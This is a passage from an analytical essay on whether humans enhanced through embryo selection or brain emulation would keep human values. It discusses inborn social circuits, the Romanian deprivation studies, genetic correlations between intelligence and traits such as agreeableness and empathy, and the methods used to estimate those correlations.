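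It is hard to explain how an inborn circuit connects to an idea that the brain has yet to learn. A genome can't contain a label for "my friend Anna is upset", because the pattern of activity that stands for Anna forms only after the child meets her, and in a different place in every brain. A crude inborn response to a face or a cry might be enough to start the learning. If another child's crying is unpleasant to hear, a toddler's cortex can learn what leads to crying and what stops it, and years later the same person may feel uneasy when reading about a famine. Byrnes has worked on this problem for years, and in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he gives only examples of the kind of mechanism to look for.

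The general idea has other support. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar proposal from 2016, in which evolution built many specific goals into the brain to train different parts of the cortex. Maps of the brain's cell types also show that, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. One would expect this if the deep structures contain many specialised circuits and the cortex repeats a general design. But the variety of cells is indirect evidence, and nobody has traced a human moral concern to the circuit it grew from.

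If Byrnes is roughly right, twin studies miss the most important genetic contribution to human values, because almost everyone shares it. The steering circuits also depend on experience, since a baby's brain can reward a familiar face only after the baby has seen that face often enough to recognize it.

### A normal genome without a normal upbringing

Romania's state institutions deprived thousands of babies of exactly that. Two research projects have followed some of those children into adulthood.

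The English and Romanian Adoptees (ERA) study began with 165 Romanian children adopted by families in England between 1990 and 1992, and 52 UK children adopted before six months of age who had no history of deprivation. The Romanian children had spent up to 43 months in institutions. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* notes that most had entered in the first weeks of life, so visible disability is unlikely to be why they were placed there. Almost none left until the regime fell in 1989. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that this nearly rules out the usual concern in such research, that the children who stayed longest were those who already had problems.

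Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the UK adoptees. Those who had spent longer often didn't, despite years in fairly comfortable English homes. Of 101 such children, 26 had marked autistic features in childhood, according to *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* reports on 164 of the original ERA participants, seen again at ages 22 to 25. More than six months of deprivation was still associated with autistic symptoms, poor attention, emotional problems and disinhibited social engagement (being as familiar with strangers as with family), but not with lasting cognitive impairment. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, an ERA paper from January 2025, treats the autistic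 symptoms and disinhibition as specific results of early deprivation, unlike emotional problems, which later misfortunes can also cause.

In these children, general ability recovered better than social behaviour did. A test of intelligence alone could have missed the damage.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project went further and ran an experiment. In 2001 its researchers recruited 136 children from the city's six institutions for young children, at an average age of 22 months, and excluded any with recognisable genetic syndromes. They drew names from a hat to place half with foster families they had trained, and the rest stayed in the usual care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes this as the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. The researchers allowed children in the second group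 to move to families later, and many did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the trial had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution. Comparing the original groups therefore probably understates how much a family helps a child.

Even so, *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the children who had gone to foster families were less irritable as teenagers than those who had stayed in institutions. The latest follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, from May 2026, examined the physical health of 139 adults with an average age of 22.6, including some who had never lived in an institution. Among the less favorable results, adults who had spent time in institutions processed fats less well, and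 those whom the researchers had sent to foster care had larger waists than those who had stayed.

These outcomes are symptoms and habits of behaviour, not direct measures of values. A person with autistic traits or a quick temper can care deeply about other people. The deprivation was also extreme, so the results may not apply to milder neglect. But they show that a child with no known genetic disorder can fail to develop ordinary social responses if the usual care is missing early enough.

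The results are compatible with the finding that parents account for about 1% of the differences in children's values. Twin researchers study ordinary families, and in nearly all of them somebody holds the baby, talks to it and comes when it cries. Care that every child in a sample receives can't explain why the children differ. The small figure means that it matters little which ordinary home a child grows up in. It doesn't measure the effect of growing up without one, which was large for the Romanian children.

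### What each route has to supply

An enhanced child probably needs only an ordinary home, not an exceptional one. Parents who choose an embryo and raise the child themselves will mostly provide that by default. The organisers of Millidge's imagined mass programme would have to find devoted carers for every baby within its first few months, and they couldn't determine a child's values by choosing its genes. Even identical twins, who share their genes and usually their home, had values that correlated at 0.5 at most on the German questionnaires.

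An emulation would keep a person's individual values only if the scan captured them. About half of the differences in the German children's values came from non-shared influences, even after correction for questionnaire error, and engineers couldn't reconstruct the effects of those influences from a person's DNA or family history. If the scan missed part of the hypothalamus or brainstem, a standard version based on other people's brains could restore the drives that everyone shares, but an unusually compassionate woman might come out with average compassion.

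That kind of error could take time to appear. The adults in Hatemi's study seem to have moved toward their own dispositions once they left their parents' influence. Similarly, an emulation with accurate memories but someone else's steering circuits might start with the original person's opinions and gradually lose them. Living among caring people might not correct the error, since years in a caring family did not fully undo the harm done to the Romanian adoptees. Engineers could try to edit the software directly if they knew which circuit was wrong.

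## How does selecting for intelligence change other traits?

Genes account for a good part of the differences in people's values, so choosing embryos for intelligence could change what the children care about, whether or not the parents intend it. This would happen through pleiotropy, in which one genetic variant affects more than one trait.

In horizontal pleiotropy, a genetic variant affects two traits separately. For example, a variant might change a receptor in both the circuits for reasoning and the circuits that produce fear. Selecting it would make a child cleverer and more anxious, but other variants might raise intelligence just as much without affecting fear. In vertical pleiotropy, a variant affects the second trait only through the first. tsvibt suggests, for example, that very intelligent people might become overconfident because others rarely correct them. If so, anything that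 raised intelligence would have that effect, including better nutrition. Avoiding particular variants wouldn't help, but a teacher who readily corrected the child might.

If the genetic variants in a score for intelligence affect other traits only through intelligence, the score's association with each trait should be a fixed fraction of intelligence's own association with that trait. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports roughly that pattern for 20 psychological traits in American children aged 9 and 10. This is evidence for vertical pleiotropy, though the analysis did not compare siblings, so differences in family background could have produced some of it.

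### How researchers estimate a genetic correlation

A genetic correlation, $r$, summarises how far the genetic influences on two traits go together. Let $\beta_X$ be the list of every variant's effect on trait X, and $\beta_Y$ the same list for trait Y. Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, define the effect correlation as

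$$\rho_\beta = \mathrm{cor}(\beta_X,\ \beta_Y)$$

The genetic correlation between two traits, X and Y, is negative if variants that raise X tend to lower Y. It can be zero even if thousands of variants affect both traits, as long as the variants that raise both are balanced by those that raise one and lower the other. A zero correlation therefore suggests that selecting for X across the whole genome won't shift Y much, but someone who edits fifty variants to raise X could still happen to pick fifty that change Y for the worse.

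Nobody knows the true effects, because a GWAS gives only a noisy estimate for each variant, which also picks up the effects of neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit with it. The usual method, LD score regression, makes use of those neighbours. If two traits share genetic influences, multiplying a variant's GWAS result for X by its result for Y should give a larger number, on average, for variants with many such neighbours. The slope of that relationship gives the genetic covariance of the traits, and dividing it by the square root of the product of their heritabilities gives $r$. The method needs only summary results, so the two GWAS can cover entirely different people.

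### Partners, parents and schooling

LD score regression assumes that people choose partners at random, but they don't. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found that, in 2,936 families, more intelligent women tended to have taller partners (a correlation of 0.18), and more intelligent men did too, though less strongly (0.11). Their children inherit variants for height from one parent and variants for intelligence from the other, so after a few generations both sets occur in the same people, even if no single variant affects both traits.

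Border and colleagues simulated two traits with no shared genetic effects and a correlation of 0.5 between partners. After three generations, LD score regression gave a genetic correlation of 0.44 instead of zero. Real couples resemble each other less than the simulated ones did. Using data on 40,697 British couples, the team estimated that partner choice alone could produce about a quarter of the genetic correlation for an average pair of traits. The problem extends to mental health. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports that partners resemble each other about as much across different conditions as on the same one.

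Correlations that arise from people's choice of partners mostly don't matter for embryo selection. Each parent's chromosomes separate at random, so an embryo that gets more of the intelligence variants on chromosome 3 is no more likely than its siblings to get the height variants on chromosome 12. Parents who choose a sperm donor for his intelligence, however, tend to select for the correlated traits too, because his ancestors' choice of partners brought those variants together in his genome.

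Family background can also bias GWAS results. Well-educated parents pass on genes, but they also provide books, money and a neighbourhood, and some of the effect of that environment can show up as an effect of the genes. Slight differences in ancestry between regions with different schools or diets cause the same problem. Researchers address both problems by comparing people within families. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a variant at random, so the genetic differences between siblings work like a randomised experiment.

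*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to siblings and parents in 17 groups of participants. Genetic correlations changed significantly for 22 pairs of traits and barely changed for many others. The correlation between years of education and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) shrank from −0.288 to −0.068, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

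Researchers often use education as a proxy for intelligence. Asking people how long they stayed at school takes seconds, so GWAS of education have had samples more than ten times as large as those of intelligence. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* found that a polygenic score for education even predicts intelligence better than one for intelligence does. But selecting embryos on education calls for particular caution, because people also stay at school because they are patient, obedient or well off, and selection would favour genes for some of those traits too.

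In Tan and colleagues' data, 48% of the variation in genome-wide association study (GWAS) effects on education was unrelated to the direct effects of people's own genes. Direct effects of common variants explained about 7% of the differences in education, half the conventional estimate. For cognitive performance, the direct and conventional estimates were almost identical, at about 19%. Herasight leaves education out of its intelligence score for this reason. Other companies' customers may not know whether their scores include education, since little compels companies to disclose the studies behind their services, according to Live Science (2026).

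### How far another trait would move

Animal breeders use a simple formula for the correlated response, the change in one trait that follows from selecting on another. If selection raises X by $\Delta X$ SDs, the expected shift in Y, also in SDs, is

$$\Delta Y = \Delta X \cdot r \cdot \frac{h_Y}{h_X}$$

where $h$ is the square root of a trait's heritability. The gain in X comes entirely from its genetic component, whose spread is only $h_X$ SDs, so it amounts to $\Delta X/h_X$ steps on the genetic scale. Multiplying by $r$ gives the matching number of steps for Y, and multiplying by $h_Y$ turns them back into ordinary SDs.

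Suppose that intelligence has a genetic correlation of −0.2 with some desirable trait, say concern for others. The number is invented, and measured correlations with temperament and psychiatric conditions differ in both size and sign. Take a heritability of 0.4 for concern and 0.6 for intelligence, the adult figure from twin studies in *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*. A gain of 3 SDs, or 45 IQ points, then gives

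$$3 \times (-0.2) \times \sqrt{0.4/0.6} \approx -0.49$$

Average concern falls by about half an SD. If concern follows a normal curve and its spread stays the same, the share of people more than 2 SDs below today's average rises from 2.3% to about 6.6%. The share more than 3 SDs below rises proportionally more, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 165.

Such percentages can make the change in any one person look worse than it is. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes how they can also exaggerate a benefit. If doctors define obesity as a BMI above 40, picking the best of ten embryos cuts the number of cases by nearly 45%. But it lowers a person's BMI by only about one point, and somebody at 40 has nearly all the health problems of somebody at 41. Likewise, the extra people below −2 SD in the example would otherwise have been between 1.5 and 2 SDs below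 average, so they would have been fairly cold anyway.

Today's gains are much smaller than 3 SDs. Picking the best of ten embryos would add about 7 IQ points, or about 0.49 SD. Picking from five would add about 5.5 points, and from twenty about 9. These estimates use a correlation of 0.45 between Herasight's genetic score and intelligence. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* got that correlation by testing the score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 American pairs and correcting for errors in the short intelligence tests.

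Even that may be optimistic. Herasight keeps the details of its score secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it and check, and few couples get ten healthy embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* calculated that selecting from ten embryos with even an ideal score built from common variants would gain only 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes between two tests a month apart. That calculation assumed that the direct effects of common variants account for 14% of the differences in IQ. Tan and colleagues' later figure of 19% would raise the limit to about 7 points.

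If selection raises intelligence by 0.49 SD, the invented correlation implies that concern for others falls by 0.08 SD. No parent would notice that difference in a child. But among a million children whose parents had all selected this way, nearly 5,000 more would fall below −2 SD in concern for others.

| Gain in intelligence | Shift in the other trait | Share below −2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% |
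| 0.49 SD (best of ten embryos today) | −0.08 SD | 2.7% |
| 3 SD | −0.49 SD | 6.6% |
| 7 SD | −1.14 SD | about 20% |

The last row deserves little confidence. The correlation and heritabilities describe today's population, and all of them can change as selection makes some variants more common and others rare. An error in $r$ also affects the prediction more when the gain is larger. If concern for others had the same genetic correlation with intelligence as BMI has with education, it would fall by 1.6 SDs using the conventional estimate of that correlation and by 0.4 SDs using the within-family estimate. If the correlation were positive, concern for others would rise. tsvibt expects most correlations among diseases and mental abilities to be weak and helpful.

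### Measured and unmeasured traits

Parents who worry about a particular side effect can select against it, provided somebody has built a score for that trait. Instead of the embryo with the highest intelligence score $S_X$, they would choose the one with the highest value of

$$S_X - r\,S_Y$$

with both scores in SDs. This combination is uncorrelated with $S_Y$, so on average the other trait stays where it was. The gain in intelligence shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.98 when $r$ is −0.2. The 45-point gain loses less than one point. Even if $r$ were −0.5, the loss would be only 13%.

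A real score for Y would give less protection. If it captured a quarter of the genetic influence on concern for others, and the overlap with intelligence were spread evenly across the genome, holding the score constant would prevent only about a quarter of the fall. Behaviour is especially hard to score. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* cites research in which common variants accounted for an average of 6% of the differences in children's behaviour.

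Some traits, such as tsvibt's examples of wisdom and kindness, may never have a usable polygenic score. A GWAS needs the same measurement from hundreds of thousands of people, and there is no quick test of wisdom. If selecting for intelligence reduced kindness, each new group of children would be a little less kind than the last, and the clinic's report would not show it. Holding a related trait such as agreeableness constant would help only to the extent that it shares genetic influences with kindness.

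Experience with dairy cows suggests that selecting for one trait can harm another, but that the harm can be corrected. Decades of selection for milk yield made cows less fertile, and the decline reversed after breeders began to select for fertility too. Changes in human values would probably be harder to correct this way, because breeders can easily tell whether a cow is pregnant and values are much harder to measure.

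### Can researchers learn from people with very high scores?

tsvibt thinks they can. An embryo that parents select, but nobody edits, has a genome that could have arisen by chance. It should turn out much like a living person with an equally high score, so researchers could find such people in existing databases and see what they are like. Millidge's objection is that the far tails contain too few people to learn from.

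Researchers need to look for people with high genetic scores rather than high achievement. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 traits, including some cognitive ones, in the British database UK Biobank. For most of these traits, people in the top 1%, the bottom 1%, or both had less extreme common-variant scores than their trait would suggest. Rare variants with large effects were a major reason. If the same is true of very high intelligence, a study of geniuses would partly examine genomes unlike those that selecting for high scores would produce.

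A rough calculation shows what tsvibt's method could detect. UK Biobank has about 500,000 participants. If their scores follow a normal curve, about 675 of them score more than 3 SDs above average. If scores correlate with IQ at 0.45, a score that high corresponds to about 20 extra IQ points. The invented correlation of −0.2 would lower this group's average concern for others by about 0.22 SD. An average over 675 people is accurate to about 0.04 SD, so researchers would easily detect the difference if the database had measured the trait.

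Only about 16 people have scores above 4 SDs. The expected fall is 0.29 SD, but an average over 16 people is accurate only to 0.25 SD. Larger databases would help slowly, since even 5 million people would include just one or two above 5 SDs. So tsvibt is right about gains of about 20 IQ points, roughly three times what embryo selection offers now. Millidge's objection is decisive for a 7 SD gain in IQ, which would require a score more than 15 SDs above average.

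tsvibt also argues that a large gain doesn't depend on any particular set of variants. In one of his illustrations, IQ is the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips, which has an SD of 50, and researchers know 1,000 of the coins. An average person has about 500 tails among those. Turning over 150 of them adds 3 SDs, so three children could get the same gain from entirely different coins. If a side effect came from particular variants, it would probably appear in one child and not the others.

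Larger gains leave less choice over which variants to use. At 7 SDs, each child needs 350 of the 500 coins, so any two children must share at least 200. Using different variants also doesn't prevent vertical pleiotropy, because that follows from intelligence itself.

### When effects stop adding up

Polygenic scores and the breeders' formula both add up the effects of individual variants. The total can be inaccurate because of dominance, where two copies of a variant have more or less than twice the effect of one, or epistasis, where a variant's effect depends on which variants the person has elsewhere in the genome.

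Souaiaia and colleagues found 108 tails of trait distributions that departed from a straight line. In 10 of them, people had more of the common variants for an extreme value than the line predicted, which dominance, epistasis or an interaction with the environment could explain. In the other 98, people had fewer than predicted, as one would expect from rare variants, so adding up the effects of individual variants may work tolerably well within the ordinary human range.

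Outside that range, the combined effect of many variants could harm the body. *Downside risks of genomic selection* discusses Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost 9 feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. Wadlow was about 15 SDs above the average male height because of a hormonal disorder, so his case isn't direct evidence about selection. But if his height itself caused some of his illness, human development can't produce a healthy body of that size. A heart can supply a body a few centimetres taller than usual, so any 50 variants for height might be harmless together, but 1,000 could be fatal.

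Selecting for intelligence could cause problems with skull size, birth, blood supply and the brain's demand for energy, according to tsvibt. He also speculates about whether brains are close to a threshold beyond which groups of neurons would come into unresolvable conflict. This possibility is the most relevant to values, because a person with such a brain might pass every physical examination and still have abnormal moods or motives.

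Selection over several generations can also reduce genetic variety. Holstein dairy cattle number many millions, but breeders have relied on so few ancestors that the breed has only as much genetic variety as a randomly mating herd of fewer than 100. Close relatives often carry the same harmful variant, and a calf that inherits it from both parents has no healthy copy to compensate. Strong selection could cause the same problem in people if many families favoured the same stretches of DNA. Clinics could sequence an embryo to check whether it had inherited matching stretches from both parents, and tsvibt guesses that the danger would be serious only if most people used strong selection for several generations.

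## Do genes for intelligence also affect temperament and empathy?

The worked examples above used an invented genetic correlation of −0.2 between intelligence and concern for others. Measurements so far suggest that intelligence's genetic correlation with agreeableness, the standard personality trait closest to kindness, is nearer to zero. Researchers can't yet tell whether its correlation with concern for others is positive or negative.

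### Test scores and temperament

Psychologists usually describe temperament with the Big Five, a set of broad traits scored from questionnaires. In *Appendix G* of a large meta-analysis, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined studies in which people took both an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire. The correlations below are corrected for error in both measures. The last two rows show narrower traits related to risk and antisocial behaviour.

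| Trait | What high scorers are like | Correlation with intelligence | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive, energetic | −0.02 | 393,929 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate, respectful, trusting | −0.01 | 329,621 |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, hard-working, responsible | 0.01 | 345,165 |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, gloomy, moody | −0.08 | 403,087 |
| Openness to experience | Curious, imaginative, fond of art | 0.26 | 280,446 |
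| Risk taking | Willing to gamble on an outcome | 0.03 | 3,975 |
| Machiavellianism | Ready to manipulate others | 0.01 | 3,247 |

More intelligent people tend to be more open to experience, mainly because they are more interested in ideas (a correlation of 0.40). They are only slightly more interested in art (0.06). They also tend to be slightly calmer, but that correlation (0.08) accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. Agreeableness is almost unrelated to intelligence on average, though the correlation varies with the people studied and the tests used. Stanek and Ones estimate that it falls between −0.12 and 0.09 in the middle 80% of settings.

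There is little evidence on antisocial traits, and some of it is contradictory. People who did better on tests of inductive reasoning, which involve working out a rule from examples, scored higher on Machiavellianism (0.13, from 72,153 people) but also on scales for being non-manipulative (0.08, from 123,436 people). They can hardly be both more and less manipulative, so at least one set of questionnaires must be measuring something other than the trait it is named for.

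### From observed correlations to genetic ones

Observed correlations mix the effects of genes with those of upbringing and experience, whereas embryo selection changes only the genes. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) point out in their review *Personality Genomics* that genetic correlations often resemble the observed ones. There are exceptions, such as openness, which had a positive genetic correlation with nearly all the psychiatric disorders in the largest personality GWAS, although studies that compare patients with healthy people typically find no link. The figures in the table are therefore only a sensible first guess at the genetic correlations.

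That GWAS comes from the Revived Genomics of Personality Consortium, which combined 46 groups of participants. DeJong (2026), announcing the study's publication in September 2026, reports that more than 1,200 variants are associated with the Big Five. The preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), covers between 611,000 and 1.14 million people, depending on the trait. Each variant has a tiny effect. A typical one for extraversion moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th.

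A single gene can influence several parts of a person's character. *Replication and characterization of CADM2 and MSRA genes on human behavior*, a study of up to 140,487 customers of the testing company 23andMe, found that variants in two genes were associated with traits from all of the Big Five personality dimensions, including altruism and anxiety. Editing one of these genes for another reason might also affect a child's altruism, though too slightly to notice.

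The consortium compared each personality trait with 67 behaviours and outcomes, including risk tolerance, antisocial behaviour and years of education, but not intelligence. The most useful genetic evidence on intelligence comes from a study of why people stay at school.

### Selecting on schooling or on test scores

Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, separated the genetic influences on cognitive performance from those on the other traits that keep people in education. They began with a GWAS of education in 1,131,881 people and a GWAS of cognitive performance in 257,841. Let $\beta^P_j$ be variant $j$'s effect on cognitive performance and $\beta^E_j$ its effect on years of education. The model then assumes that

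$$\beta^P_j = c\,\gamma_j, \qquad \beta^E_j = a\,\gamma_j + b\,\nu_j$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the variant's cognitive effect, $\nu_j$ is whatever else it does to keep people in education, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the method estimates from the data. Rearranging gives

$$\nu_j = \frac{1}{b}\left(\beta^E_j - \frac{a}{c}\,\beta^P_j\right)$$

$\nu_j$ is zero if a variant lengthens schooling by exactly as much as its effect on test scores would predict, and positive if it lengthens schooling without improving test scores. Calculating $\nu_j$ for every variant produces a new GWAS of everything that helps people stay in education apart from cognitive performance. The model makes these effects uncorrelated, across the genome, with the effects on cognitive performance.

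*Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment* summarises results in which the non-cognitive part of educational attainment had positive genetic correlations with conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and risk tolerance. The cognitive part had negative or no genetic correlations with these traits.

So parents who choose an embryo by its score for education would tend to get a child who is a little more diligent, sociable and agreeable, and also a little more willing to take risks. Parents who choose by a score for test performance would get none of these changes, or slight changes in the opposite direction. The difference follows from how the two parts combine. If $\rho$ is the genetic correlation between schooling and test performance, a trait's genetic correlation with schooling is

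$$r_E = \rho\,r_\gamma + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;r_\nu$$

where $r_\gamma$ and $r_\nu$ are its correlations with the cognitive and non-cognitive parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\rho$ is 0.7 and that agreeableness has a correlation of −0.1 with the cognitive part and 0.15 with the non-cognitive part. Its correlation with schooling is then about 0.04. Selecting on test performance would make children slightly less agreeable, and selecting on schooling would make them very slightly more so. Two companies could both advertise a score for intelligence and move their customers' children in opposite directions, if one of them had mixed education into its score.

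The subtraction is imperfect, as Demange and colleagues acknowledge, because intelligence and other skills influence each other as a child grows up. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* makes a more damaging criticism. The cognitive GWAS relied on one short test, which can't capture all of intelligence, so the non-cognitive part still included some intelligence and had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with other measures of it. A later study, *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, addressed the problem by adding tests of memory, processing speed and other abilities. The leftover intelligence probably makes the difference between the two kinds of selection look smaller than it is, because it makes the non-cognitive part's pattern slightly more like the cognitive part's.

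If variants that improve test scores do go with slightly lower conscientiousness, the reason may be that quick children never need to learn careful habits. Observed correlations fit this idea to some extent. People who do better on tests of fluid ability, which require solving unfamiliar problems, are somewhat less conscientious (−0.14) and noticeably less orderly (−0.32). If habits formed at school explain the pattern, the variants affect conscientiousness through their effect on ability, which is called vertical pleiotropy, and a demanding teacher could counteract the effect.

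Schooling can also change temperament. Schwaba and colleagues used genetic variants as a natural experiment to test whether more education causes personality change, and found signs that it alters several traits. An enhanced child who spends longer at university would presumably change in the same ways, whichever variants the parents had selected.

Selection for intelligence would probably make people more patient. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* found negative genetic correlations between cognitive traits and the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. But patience makes people better at pursuing any goal, including harmful ones such as fraud.

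### Reading feelings and caring about them

*Genome-wide association study of emotional empathy in children* defines emotional empathy as sharing another person's feelings and cognitive empathy as understanding them. A poker player, for example, needs to understand an opponent's feelings but does better without sharing them. Emotional empathy matters more for keeping human values because it gives people a motive to help.

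Researchers have better tests of how well people read feelings. In the best known, the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, people see photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose the word that fits the person's state of mind. The test also draws on general abilities. *Predictors of performance on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (Eddy and Hansen, 2020) found that working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, helped predict the scores of 180 students. *Cognitive Empathy as Imagination* (Nahal, Hurd and colleagues, 2021), which tested 1,168 students, found that scores were more closely associated with imagination than with social ability.

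Genes that help with intelligence tests seem to help with reading feelings too. In *Genetic contribution to 'theory of mind' in adolescence*, Warrier and Baron-Cohen (2018) studied 4,577 children aged 13 who had taken a test of how well they attributed emotions to moving triangles. Children with higher polygenic scores for cognitive aptitude or for the Eyes test did better. A polygenic score for self-reported empathy made no detectable difference.

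The empathy score is too weak to show that intelligence shares genes with reading people but not with caring about them. It rests on the kind of data in *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, a GWAS of 46,861 23andMe customers who completed the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire about how they respond to other people's feelings. No single variant passed the threshold for significance. Common variants together accounted for 11% of the differences between people, whereas twin studies attribute 48% of the differences in emotional empathy to all genetic influences. A score from that GWAS could easily fail to predict a child's performance even if the underlying genes mattered.

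The Empathy Quotient also combines recognising emotions with responding to them, so even a much larger GWAS of it would not isolate caring.

Observed correlations between intelligence and compassion are no more dependable. Stanek and Ones (2023) report a correlation of 0.26, which would support the case for enhancement. But about 99% of the 357,568 people in that analysis took part in Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. When Stanek and Ones repeated the analysis without that survey, in *Appendix H*, the correlation fell to −0.01, based on only 3,021 people.

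The Project Talent data also raised the correlations of intelligence with calmness, tidiness, hard work, sociability and self-esteem. The brighter students may really have had more of these traits, but it seems at least as likely that they were quicker to see which answers would make a good impression, or filled in the form more carefully. Among 41,967 people, none of them from Project Talent, compassion had a correlation of −0.07 with scores on tests of fluid ability.

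Surveys that ask people how much they care about others probably also include too few of those who care least. Schwaba and colleagues found that British volunteers with more of the variants for agreeableness were more likely to complete optional questionnaires, so the people who care least may be the least willing to take part.

Dishonest self-description seems to be a limited problem. In Estonia, 73,983 people rated their own personalities and 20,269 received ratings from someone close to them. The genetic correlation between the two kinds of rating was 0.95 for agreeableness, so largely the same variants influence how agreeable people say they are and how agreeable those close to them say they are.

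The genetic correlation for agreeableness between Western regions averaged 0.65, compared with 0.86 or more for each of the other Big Five traits. Schwaba and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference with a made-up example. If some variants make people sarcastic, and Americans find sarcasm ruder than the British do, the same variants will lower agreeableness more in America. A GWAS of agreeableness therefore partly measures local manners, so it is a poor basis for predicting whether an enhanced child will care about strangers.

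### Do weak scores mean weak effects?

Polygenic scores predict personality poorly. In five groups of participants, the consortium's scores accounted for an average of 1.0% of the differences in agreeableness and 3.6% of those in extraversion. A sceptic might reasonably doubt that side effects on such poorly predicted traits are worth worrying about.

Genetic scores predict personality weakly mostly because geneticists have identified so little of the genetic influence on it. Twin and family studies estimate that personality is 30% to 60% heritable, while common variants account for about 10% of the variation. Schwaba and colleagues attribute the gap partly to rare variants, interactions between variants, and the very short questionnaires used in many personality GWAS. For agreeableness, allowing for questionnaire error and differences between groups roughly doubles the common-variant estimate,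 from 4.8% to 10.5%.

An embryo chosen for intelligence carries the undiscovered variants too, so they can change the child's temperament even though no score includes them.

Even genetic scores that predict personality only weakly are associated with serious behaviour. Among young American adults at risk of delinquency, those whose genes predicted low agreeableness and high neuroticism were more likely to have run away from home, been suspended from school, or pulled a knife or gun on someone. The scores predicted differences between fraternal twins and between strangers equally well, so they don't merely reflect family circumstances. Scores for education, by contrast, predict differences between twins less well than differences between strangers.

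A weak score limits how much parents could deliberately change a child's temperament. Since the agreeableness score correlates with the trait at only 0.10, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would be about 0.11 SD more agreeable than the average of the ten. For extraversion the gain would be about 0.2 SD. These gains are too small to let anyone design a child's personality, and a parent or government that wanted obedient children would get very little from them.

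The same limit weakens the safeguard of holding the agreeableness score constant. If the true heritability of agreeableness is 40% and the score explains 1% of the differences between people, holding it constant would prevent only about a fortieth of any fall in agreeableness.

Clinics would also struggle to detect a side effect from the embryos' scores. If selection for intelligence reduced agreeableness by 0.3 SD through variants across the genome, the average agreeableness score would drop by only about 0.08 SD. A clinic would need roughly 700 selected embryos to distinguish a drop that small from chance.

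### Expected changes in agreeableness and empathy

The formula for a correlated response converts these correlations into expected changes in the average child. The table below uses observed correlations from Stanek and Ones in place of the missing genetic ones. It assumes a heritability of 0.6 for intelligence, 0.4 for agreeableness and 0.48 for compassion. The figure for compassion is the twin estimate for emotional empathy.

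| Trait and source of the correlation | Correlation | Change for a 1 SD gain | Change for a 3 SD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, average | −0.01 | −0.01 SD | −0.02 SD |
| Agreeableness, low end of settings | −0.12 | −0.10 SD | −0.29 SD |
| Compassion, without Project Talent | −0.01 | −0.01 SD | −0.03 SD |
| Compassion, fluid-ability tests | −0.07 | −0.06 SD | −0.19 SD |
| Compassion, with Project Talent | 0.26 | +0.23 SD | +0.70 SD |

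A gain of 1 SD is about twice what choosing among ten embryos offers today. The falls in that column are all a tenth of an SD or less, which would be too small to notice among the ordinary differences between siblings.

The largest fall for a 3 SD gain in intelligence is 0.29 SD. The average enhanced child would therefore move by less than half the gap between men and women on the Empathy Quotient, where women score 0.65 SD higher. If agreeableness follows a normal curve, the share of people more than 2 SDs below today's average would rise from 2.3% to about 4.4%. Compared with the share among unenhanced siblings, that would be a real deterioration, though a much smaller one than the hypothetical correlation of −0.2 implied.

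The large rise in the last row is the least believable figure in the table. It depends on a single survey and fits poorly with Demange and colleagues' finding that the genetic correlation between cognitive performance and agreeableness is negative or absent.

A direct estimate of the genetic correlation between intelligence and caring would replace these stand-ins, but it would need to be precise. The empathy GWAS estimated its genetic correlation with autism at −0.27, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.14 higher or lower. With the same uncertainty, an estimate for intelligence would predict the change in empathy from a 1 SD gain in intelligence to within about 0.13 SD either way, which parents could probably accept. For a 3 SD gain, the margin would be nearly 0.4 SD, larger than any fall in the table.

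## Do genes for intelligence also affect the risk of psychiatric conditions?

Some psychiatric conditions change what people care about or how they act on it. During a manic episode, a careful parent may spend money saved for their children. A person with psychosis may believe that a loving sister is poisoning them, and a severely depressed person may love their friends and still not answer the phone. Autistic people often find it hard to read other people's intentions. None of these conditions makes a person bad, and many people come out of an episode with the same commitments as before. But if selecting for intelligence made mania or psychosis much more common, enhanced children would keep human values less reliably than their unenhanced siblings.

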